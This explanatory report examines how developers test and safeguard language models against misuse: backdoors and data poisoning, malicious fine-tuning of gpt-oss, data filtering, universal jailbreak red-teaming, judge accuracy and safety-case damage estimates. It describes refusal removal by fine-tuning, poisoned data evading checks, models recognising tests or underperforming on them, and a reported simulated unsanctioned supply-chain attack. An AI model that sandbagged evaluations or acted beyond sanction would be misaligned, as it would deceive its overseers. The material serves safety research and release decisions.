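If inspecting a finished model can't reveal every backdoor, a developer can try to control how the model is trained. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that it followed the agreed procedure correctly. The customer, or a group of servers with at least one honest member, would have to supply the random numbers used in training, because a trainer who chooses those numbers can plant a backdoor without changing anything else. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than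 the training itself. This approach is also much harder to use when the customer is paying for the trainer's expertise and so can't specify the procedure in advance.

A check that takes less computation is to repeat parts of the training and see whether the results match. *PoTS* (2025) repeats training steps but recalculates only the model's last layers. For most of the small models it tested, the results shifted noticeably when about 10 percent of the training batches contained poison that the trainer had concealed. Souly and colleagues used far smaller amounts of poison in their experiments.

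Both methods check whether the trainer did what it claimed, so they can't detect poison in data that everyone agreed to use. If an honest developer trains on 250 poisoned web pages, repeating the training will reproduce the backdoor.

A developer can guard against backdoors more easily if it trains the model itself. It chooses the code and the random numbers, so an outsider can't use either of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions. An insider still could, unless the company also limits who can change the code and parameters. Outsiders can still poison the data, but the developer can search that data, trace suspicious behaviour back to it and retrain without the poisoned examples. A company that downloads an open-weight model usually can't do any of this, because it has only the finished model to examine. A scan that finds nothing can't prove that the model has no backdoor.

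## Fine-tuning a model on harmful data to test the worst case

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and a few of those people will want it to help them do harm. Customers of a fine-tuning service can do some of this too, although the company keeps the parameters. To find out what these people might achieve, a developer can fine-tune a copy of its own model to be as dangerous as possible, measure what the copy can do, and keep it private. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this and calls the method malicious fine-tuning.

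Malicious fine-tuning differs from data poisoning because it changes only the attacker's private copy of the model, so the attacker has no reason to hide the change and needs no trigger. The developer can't prevent it by screening its own training data, because the harmful training happens after release. The two attacks overlap when a customer of a fine-tuning service mixes a few harmful examples into harmless ones to get them past the company's checks.

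The test has to measure how easily someone can remove the model's refusals and how much dangerous ability the model has once they are gone. If a cinema's chatbot was trained on the script of next month's film, a little fine-tuning will probably get it to reveal the ending. If it was never trained on the script, it can only guess the ending, even after fine-tuning removes every refusal.

### How little it takes to remove refusals

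Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. This cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service, and afterwards the model complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 also lost most of its refusals after training on 100 or fewer harmful examples. By comparison, developers use thousands or even millions of examples to teach a model to be safe.

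Harmless fine-tuning data also weakened the refusals, but to a lesser extent. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high-school students whose makers trust the original model's safety training and don't check it again.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are more susceptible to fine-tuning on datasets with a small share of harmful examples. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each. In the poisoned datasets, 25 to 100 of the examples (0.5 to 2 percent) were harmful. A judge model then scored the answers to 50 harmful requests from 0 to 1, and the researchers recorded how much the score had risen.

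Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour. If the regression used natural logarithms, each doubling in size added about 0.04 to the rise, so a model with 72 billion parameters would gain about 0.24 more than one with 1.5 billion. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, perhaps only because its smallest model was unusually easy to corrupt. Another experiment tested whether models would learn a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code when the year was 2025. Larger models again seemed more susceptible, but a trend that strong would occur by chance about one time in eight.

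These results matter most to companies that sell fine-tuning and screen their customers' data, because a small share of harmful data is hard to spot. An abuser who has the model's parameters can train on much more than 2 percent harmful data, since nobody screens it.

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models now have several defences. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists four: screening the training data, mixing in safety examples, testing the fine-tuned model and filtering its answers. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on their harmful dataset, OpenAI's system detected the harmful behaviour in the fine-tuned models and disabled them. But researchers have got past such checks, and *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning could still remove almost all of a model's refusals.

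OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to an email quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, and their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Customers already had few models to choose from. A customer writing in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* mentions only variants of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are well behind OpenAI's current models.

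With open-weight models, an abuser doesn't have to get past a provider. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 of these models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and the defences largely failed. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale for harm'* (2026) seems to describe the same project, and reports that the researchers found ways to defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21.

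Many abusers won't need to do any training. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that the sharing site Hugging Face had about 7,000 models that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) adds that removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but had recently become much easier and more popular. FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed that a jailbreak prompt is enough to get past some models' safeguards.

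A developer that plans to publish a model's parameters should therefore assume that someone will remove the model's refusals, and focus on what it can do without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software that strips the safeguards from an open model so that testers can measure its dangerous abilities.

### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company removed the refusals from the more capable one, gpt-oss-120b, and then tried to make it better at causing harm.

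The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. The attacker could collect specialist data but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it in biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas in which OpenAI tracks the risk of severe harm. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because the model was far below the danger level there.

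For biology, the researchers trained the model on specialist tasks and on making better use of a web browser. They compared it with three Chinese open-weight models and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

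| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 |
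| Troubleshooting protocols that aren't online | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit (average) | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

On the long-answer questions, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the approximate score of human experts. A developer who tested only the released version would not have learned how well the model could answer these questions. The fine-tuned version still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, despite specific training for that task.

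Training in cybersecurity barely improved the model's test scores. The tests included capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the solver has to find a hidden string of text, and simulated networks that require a longer attack. On professional-level puzzles, the improvement was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints.

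The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. Web browsing didn't make up for this. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent.

An attacker could also retry. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. That many attempts may be practical for someone using their own computers to search public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

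The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models, but that the extra risk was small. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the parameters. The company's process also considers how an attack might happen and what safeguards are available.

### Is "no worse than other open models" good enough?

The comparison with other open models probably overstated even the small extra risk from gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other models, which could therefore be more dangerous than their scores suggest. If so, the lead of gpt-oss is smaller than the table shows.

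The scores are less reassuring, because some have margins of error of several percentage points and most of the tests substitute harmless tasks for steps in a real attack. Two models with similar scores might differ in how much they help a beginner, for example if one makes fewer things up or is easier to run.

A government could also spend far more on training than the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined. They list several limits of their tests. Their hacking data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, their tools were simple, and they did no further pretraining on the biology texts that had been filtered out. Real attackers have more time too. Nobody can recall published parameters, so people can apply the training methods of 2026 or 2030 to a model from 2025.

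One reply is that the same attacker could train Kimi K2 or DeepSeek R1 just as hard. This is a reasonable defence of the claim about extra risk, as long as gpt-oss doesn't respond to training better than those models, which the study didn't test. But it doesn't show that the release is safe. If a rich attacker could turn all these models into competent assistants for making biological weapons, a new model would be very dangerous even if it were no more dangerous than the others. Releasing it would also let an attacker choose from one more model and use whichever responded best.

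The comparison with o3 comes closer to measuring absolute risk, because OpenAI had judged o3 against a fixed threshold. But that judgement could be wrong, and o3 may have been only just below the threshold. OpenAI had begun to treat another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology a few weeks before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues urge developers to consider absolute risk, since with a moving baseline, open models could pass the threshold through a series of small increases.

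Malicious fine-tuning can only set a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. If the fine-tuned copy is dangerous, the developer has a strong reason not to publish the parameters. If it isn't, the model may be harmless, or the developer may not have trained it well enough.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

A developer could instead try to limit the harmful knowledge in a model that an attacker could uncover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from the pretraining data of several 6.9-billion-parameter models and trained each from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

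The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4 percent of the main pretraining data and 9.4 percent of the data for the final stage. A gentler version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged in the final stage, and removed only 5 percent of that stage's documents. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training and didn't reduce the models' general knowledge.

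The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original test was easy to game, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also scored each possible answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

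The researchers then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of related text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also quickly undid those later defences, but it didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

This is a large relative improvement, but 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $100 of computing at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the larger obstacle. The makers of the questions and texts used in these tests reported spending over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. That could stop an amateur, but the attacker imagined in OpenAI's study has at least a million dollars and could afford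 it.

Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding one of the later defences made it much harder for the models to use the passage, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. However, an abuser who already has the right passage could read it themselves, so they gain less from the model.

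The method seems to work best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that it didn't reliably prevent general tendencies, such as writing toxic text. It would probably be hard to apply to hacking, because attackers and ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge.

OpenAI had tried milder filtering on gpt-oss, removing some harmful text and roughly halving the data from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals of both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full amount, and compared them. The two models did about equally well in biology. This doesn't necessarily contradict O'Brien and colleagues, since half of the data may still contain most of the facts.

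It is also unclear how well filtering works in much more capable models, which might infer the missing facts. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports a related problem in models trained on DNA and protein sequences. Harmful knowledge could persist despite the filtering, and researchers recovered it with common techniques.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

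At least one other developer, Thinking Machines, has since run a test like OpenAI's. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in July that the company had published the parameters of its model Inkling and would publish those of a smaller version after testing. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines, describes the company's own safety tests, tests by four outside organisations and a worst-case fine-tuning study. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

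OpenAI had relied on a similar comparison, but Thinking Machines calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, for example because people can customise it or give it images and audio.

For more dangerous models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. A company could offer fine-tuning on its own computers before publishing the model's parameters, so that it could monitor customers and cut off abusers. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. In July it had not yet decided what evidence should be required to move a model from one stage to the next.

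Open-weight models have become much more capable since gpt-oss. Amazon (2026) published benchmark results on December 1 with its own open-weight model, Ergo. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, both higher than OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra at 71.2. The open models were still far behind Astra on Terminal-Bench Science, where Kimi scored 35.7, Ergo 21.3 and Astra 67.9.

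This makes OpenAI's cybersecurity result a poor guide to the newer models. Extra training did little for gpt-oss largely because it was bad at long tasks, and models that can do difficult software engineering are probably better at them. The newer models' developers would need to repeat the test. Outsiders can also run it on any published model, with tools such as *TamperBench*, but their results come too late to affect the release.

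## What clean test results can and cannot justify

When a developer argues that a model is safe to release because red teamers could no longer misuse it, the argument needs five premises:

1. The tests cover the ways people will try to misuse the model.
2. The testers worked at least as hard as real abusers will.
3. The judge recognises harm when it occurs.
4. The system that the testers examined is the system that the developer releases.
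5. The failures that remain are tolerable, given how severe they are and how fast the developer can fix them.

The conclusion is less certain than any single premise. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 59 percent sure that all five are true. If any premise is false, the clean result is no longer good evidence of safety, though the model may still be safe.

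OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the three models Sol, Terra and Luna, is a good test of the argument. OpenAI treats all three as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity, so it had to rely on its safeguards instead of arguing that the models lacked dangerous abilities. It tested those safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release.

### Do the tests cover what abusers will try?

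A developer can count failures in a realistic sample of prompts or search for prompts that cause them, and OpenAI did both. It ran its deployment simulation on past ChatGPT conversations and predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in 100,000 of Sol's answers would break OpenAI's harassment policy. It also spent over 700,000 processor-hours, or about 80 years on one processor, searching for universal jailbreaks.

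Sampling, like the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, relies on future prompts resembling past ones. OpenAI's sample also left out conversations with images and all conversations from users who hadn't allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. A careful abuser would probably refuse that permission, so the sample may underrepresent the users who matter most for finding rare abuse.

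Searching doesn't need realistic prompts, but it relies on including the methods abusers will use. It also doesn't give a failure rate, and a search that finds nothing is weak evidence about other kinds of attack. Despite the 80 processor-years, human experts at UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing that OpenAI describes, often within hours. Neither approach is likely to find a backdoor whose trigger no tester knows.

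Nobody has a complete list of possible attacks, but a developer's tests only need to cover the routes to serious harm, which are far fewer than the possible prompts. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) suggest testing harmful tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless work. If red teamers can't get the model's help with those, abusers probably can't get its help with other harmful tasks in the same category. They admit that this is difficult when there are many routes to harm, so the argument is probably weaker for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

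### Did the testers work hard enough?

What testers manage to do is only a lower bound on what others could do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that developers therefore have to protect against more than the abilities they have seen, without knowing how much more. After release, many more people attack the model, some of them for months, and they share what they find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access and information.

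A developer can partly make up for testers' limited time by giving them better access. OpenAI let UK AISI and four private red-teaming organisations see how its classifiers labelled each request and how its monitoring model reasoned about it. Real attackers see neither. The private organisations had more than a month. If testers with this access had found nothing, that would have been much more reassuring than outsiders finding nothing. The testers' success is harder to interpret, because an attacker without the same access might need far longer than UK AISI's few hours.

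How much a clean result shows also depends on the testers' motivation. An employee who owns shares in the developer may profit from failing to find a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues would exclude such people, pay testers for successful attacks, and drop contractors who do much worse than the others. They would also let the red team buy jailbreaks on black markets and start with whichever harmful requests looked easiest. Someone carrying out a real project couldn't choose requests that way.

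Testing "as hard as real abusers" means little until the developer specifies which abusers. Clymer and colleagues' argument covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A month of professional red teaming is probably more effort than most of these novices would make alone, but not more than a government could make. Novices can also use other people's work. FAR.AI's automated attacks, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, found no universal jailbreak for Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that got Sol to help with cyberattacks.

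### Would the judge notice?

Suppose one answer in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. In 100,000 answers, it will flag about one harmful answer and 100 harmless ones. So only about 1 percent of the flagged answers are harmful, even though the judge classifies about 99.9 percent of all answers correctly.

False alarms also make the failure rate hard to estimate. Let *e* be the true rate of harmful answers, *s* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The share of all answers that it flags is

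*s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*),

so the developer can recover the true rate as

*e* = (share flagged − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

In the example, the judge flags about 0.101 percent of answers. If the developer thinks *f* is 0.09 percent instead of 0.1 percent, its estimate of *e* will be eleven times too high. If it thinks *f* is 0.11 percent, the estimate will be below zero. To measure a failure rate this low, the developer would have to know the judge's false-alarm rate very precisely.

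OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. It reduces the problem by comparing Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, under the same simulation and labels, so that many of the errors affect both models. The comparison can show that Sol is about as safe as GPT-5.5, but the absolute rates of these behaviours remain uncertain.

A more direct remedy is for people to read everything the judge flags. A million answers would produce about 1,000 false alarms and ten real cases, which a small team could read in a few days. A second judge model could do some of this work. If its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would cut the 1,000 false alarms to about one. But language models often make the same mistakes, so the reduction would be smaller.

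Harm that the judge misses is harder to detect, because someone reading unflagged answers at random might need to read hundreds of thousands to find one harmful answer. Developers instead test the judge on examples that experts have already labelled. OpenAI tested the monitors that protect its released models this way, and they caught 94.8 percent of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity ones.

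If a judge missed harmful answers as often as the cybersecurity monitor did, and missed them at random, the upper limit from a clean test would rise by only about a quarter. But the misses may not be random, because a prompt that disguises a request well enough to get past the safety classifier may also get past a judge trained on similar examples. The judge could catch 80 percent of harmful answers on average but almost none of those produced by the one attack that works.

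A long search can also report failures that didn't happen, because the judge's false alarms will eventually make a persistent attacker model appear to succeed against a target that never misbehaves. OpenAI warns that its own jailbreak test becomes less stable with many attempts, since both the model and the judge must withstand every one.

### Is the tested system the one people will use?

Developers often change a model's safeguards late because testers have found problems. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI found a universal jailbreak. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration issue then prevented UK AISI from verifying how well the final safeguards worked, so it had a result only for an earlier version.

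A successful retest can also mislead. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search got Sol to solve 10 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity test. After OpenAI added more safeguards, the same jailbreak solved none. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed that jailbreak, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop a different one, because OpenAI designed them with the known attack in mind. By launch, OpenAI had also worked to fix the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had found, but UK AISI still expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

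Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team's prompts out of the safeguards' training data, except for routine patching of the kind that would also happen after release. Otherwise the safeguards may learn to stop only those testers. A developer that makes a large late change could also bring in new testers who haven't seen the earlier versions.

A single model may also reach customers in several forms. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging each major form's safeguards separately, because safeguards may differ between customers and platforms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) instead treats most results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with more computation per answer. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computation could matter.

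Added tools can make the premise false after release, even if the developer changes nothing. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the example of new agent frameworks, software that lets a model plan and carry out long tasks. Someone else may publish a framework that gives the model abilities it didn't have during the tests.

A clean test result can apply to a released system that differs from the tested one, as long as the tested one is at least as easy to misuse. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which the institute turned off the model's cybersecurity classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them. If a model behaves well without classifiers, adding them is unlikely to make it behave worse. But a clean result from a model tested without web access or an agent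 framework gives no such assurance about a product that has both.

### What if the model recognises the test?

A model can also behave differently because it detects a test. Test prompts often look artificial. They may come from a well-known list, describe an implausible situation or leave out the clutter of a real conversation. A model that has learned to associate such signs with testing may refuse more often than it would with a real abuser, or hide what it can do. The test result is then wrong even though the tested system is technically identical to the released one.

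A model behaving differently when tested is probably a smaller problem for jailbreak tests than for tests of misalignment. Real jailbreakers also send strange, artificial prompts, so a model that becomes cautious when it sees them will be cautious with attackers too. The problem is greater for tests of dangerous abilities, because a developer may release a model with weak safeguards if it deliberately does badly on them.

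Clymer and colleagues give two reasons for setting aside models that fake good behaviour. Such a model is unlikely to have goals that involve helping novices cause large-scale harm, and language models in 2025 didn't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. Developers need to recheck the second reason for each new model, since more capable models may be better at recognising tests.

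Realistic tests are harder to recognise. When OpenAI simulated its employees' coding sessions, it showed Sol a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. Sol picked the simulated one 42 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Recognising a simulation from inside it, with no real session for comparison, is probably harder still. But these were ordinary coding sessions, and a months-long criminal project would be much harder to imitate convincingly.

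### From failed attacks to a safety case

Even if all of this goes well, some jailbreaks will remain, and the developer has to decide whether they are tolerable. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends a process with five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, and by whom.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep abusers out and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
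3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders collect or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The last step is the hardest, because red teams measure their results in hours of effort, while a decision about risk needs an estimate of harm. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at UK AISI, show one way to estimate harm from those hours. In their safety case, they argue that the model adds less than a chosen amount of expected damage per year through one route, such as a particular kind of attack.

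Experts first write a set of harmful requests that someone following this route would need to make. Red teamers try to get useful answers from the model, and the developer records how many requests each red teamer has got the model to fulfill after each hour of work. Graders score every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards.

When the developer would have banned a tester's account, it tells the tester and adds a time penalty instead, because a real ban would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. The size of the penalty depends on how long a separate red team takes to regain access after a ban.

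### From hours per jailbreak to expected damage

The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that an abuser succeeds after spending *t* hours on the whole project. If *a* people attempt it each year and each success causes damage *D*, the expected damage per year is

*a* × *D* × (average of *p*(*t*)),

where the average reflects how long different people persist before giving up. The developer calculates this once for a world without the model and once for a world with the protected model. The difference is the damage that the model adds. (The paper's formula for a world without the model contains the success curve for the unprotected model, which appears to be a misprint.)

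Red-team results enter through *E*(*r*), the hours it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. If people make *Q* requests per hour of work with an unprotected model, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* hours. With safeguards, they take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) hours and bring the abuser equally close to success:

*p*(protected, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unprotected, *r*/*Q*).

Suppose, as an invented example, finding a jailbreak takes 30 hours and it works for ten requests before the developer patches it. Bans add another 20 hours. Evading the safeguards then takes 50 hours for ten requests, or five hours each. If an abuser with an unprotected model would make one request for every five hours of work, the safeguards double the length of the project. The chance of success after 400 hours is the same as it would be after 200 hours without safeguards.

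| Hours before giving up | People per year | Success without the model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 400 | 25 | 0.4% | 4% | 1% |
| 800 | 5 | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.27 | 2.2 | 0.59 |

If each success causes $100 million of damage, the unprotected model adds $193 million of expected damage per year and the protected model adds $32 million. A developer that limits added expected damage to $50 million per year could release the protected model.

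The result depends heavily on numbers that no red team can measure. If 200 people made the attempt each year instead of 100, the protected model would add $64 million and the developer would have to hold it back, even though its safeguards were the same. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think using such a model is still generally better than using none, but a developer that relies on one should publish its guesses with the result.

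### How fast is fast enough?

Once someone posts a jailbreak online, others can use it with almost no effort, even if it took 30 hours to find. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the developer to keep testing after release and, if the forecast risk approaches the limit, to reduce it within a month by fixing the safeguards or restricting access.

The one-month period was checked with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With the example settings, the annual risk took three months to pass the limit, because people needed time to turn the model's answers into a successful attack. The developer would have had two months to spare.

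This reasoning fails for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. It also assumes abusers gain nothing by asking for more than a fixed number of answers per day. Someone who collected every answer in the first week could continue the project after the developer had fixed the jailbreak. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict access to the copies.

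### Planes that don't crash in testing

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to how AI researchers have borrowed safety cases from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. They argue that in safety cases for AI, developers mostly infer that a model is safe because they found no problems with it at release. A badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that approves a decision someone has already made.

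The criticism applies only partly to Clymer and colleagues, who require testing and repairs throughout a model's use. But they start from a finished model and don't consider whether the developer could have made it less dangerous earlier, for example by filtering its training data. They also cite only "expert assessment" as evidence for several claims, including that the test requests represent what abusers would ask and that the numbers in the damage calculation are conservative enough.

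Feakins and colleagues also ask how to decide what risk is tolerable. If a catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of one outweighs every benefit. British safety regulation handles this by requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the money, time and effort needed to do more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

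The British principle can be stricter than a fixed limit. In the invented example, the protected model adds $32 million of expected damage, which is below the $50 million limit. If another classifier could halve that damage for $1 million a year, the principle would still require the developer to install it. A developer could reasonably use both, treating the limit as a maximum and using the principle to decide how far below it to go.

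Better experiments could replace some of the guesses. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call for safety research to focus on measuring how much AI increases what its users can do. Such studies could provide the success rates in the table by having people attempt harmless substitutes for the real task. They couldn't show how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage it would do. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that evaluations can assess a model, its safeguards or its effect on human performance, but that none directly measures biological risk.

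## How findings have changed release decisions

When red teamers find a way to misuse a model, the developer can do more than release it unchanged or cancel it.

| Option | Effect on misuse | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release with the existing safeguards | Leaves the remaining failures to monitoring and later fixes | Abusers can use any jailbreak the testers missed |
| Delay | Gives the developer time to improve the safeguards | Every user waits, including those who would never ask about a dangerous topic |
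| Stronger classifiers | Block more of the dangerous requests | They also block more harmless ones |
| Access for vetted users only | Keeps most abusers out while defenders use the full model | Honest users who can't get vetted go without |
| Withdrawal after release | Ends misuse through the developer's own service | People who rely on the model lose it without warning |

A developer can combine these options, and in June 2026 Anthropic used the last three on one model within four days. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release, because copies remain on other people's computers. That is one reason OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous before publishing its weights.

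### What the companies' frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that links a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. The frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company describes a level of ability at which misuse could cause severe harm, and tests whether the model has reached it. If it has, the company must decide that its safeguards are good enough before it releases the model to everyone. Red-team results are a large part of the evidence for that decision.

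The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls this level High. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards, and the company's leaders make the decision. OpenAI has since added a requirement for safety cases. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model that reaches one can't go on general release until an internal governance body has accepted its safety case.

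Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how such a framework works in practice. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Anthropic's specialists write up the test results, colleagues comment on them, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.

| Area | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5 |
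|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Treated as past the lower threshold, but below the higher one |
| Cyberattacks | Gives meaningful help with known techniques | Carries out whole operations alone and develops new techniques | In the lower tier |

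Anthropic judged that the model was below the higher threshold in both areas, but added new safeguards in both. It said the biological judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. One reason was an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams that had one. Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but with only six teams, luck could easily have hidden a real advantage.

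The thresholds therefore set a minimum, and Anthropic decided for itself whether to go beyond it. In this case it chose to be more cautious, but a company under commercial pressure could use an unclear result to justify doing less.

### What testers found before June 9

In April, Anthropic released its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of companies and organisations that defend important software. Access was limited to this group, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

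Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards use a probe to scan the model's internal activations during every conversation. If the probe finds something suspicious, a separate language model helps decide whether to block the conversation. When a conversation is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Sending a request to a weaker model helps only if that model is much less dangerous. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4 percent of trials on flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description, the scores were much closer, at 83.8 and 78.1 percent. Falling back to Opus 4.8 therefore reduces the ability to exploit flaws far more than the ability to find them.

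Several groups tested the safeguards before launch. The table combines results from the system card, Anthropic's launch announcement (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026) and SC Media.

| Test | Result |
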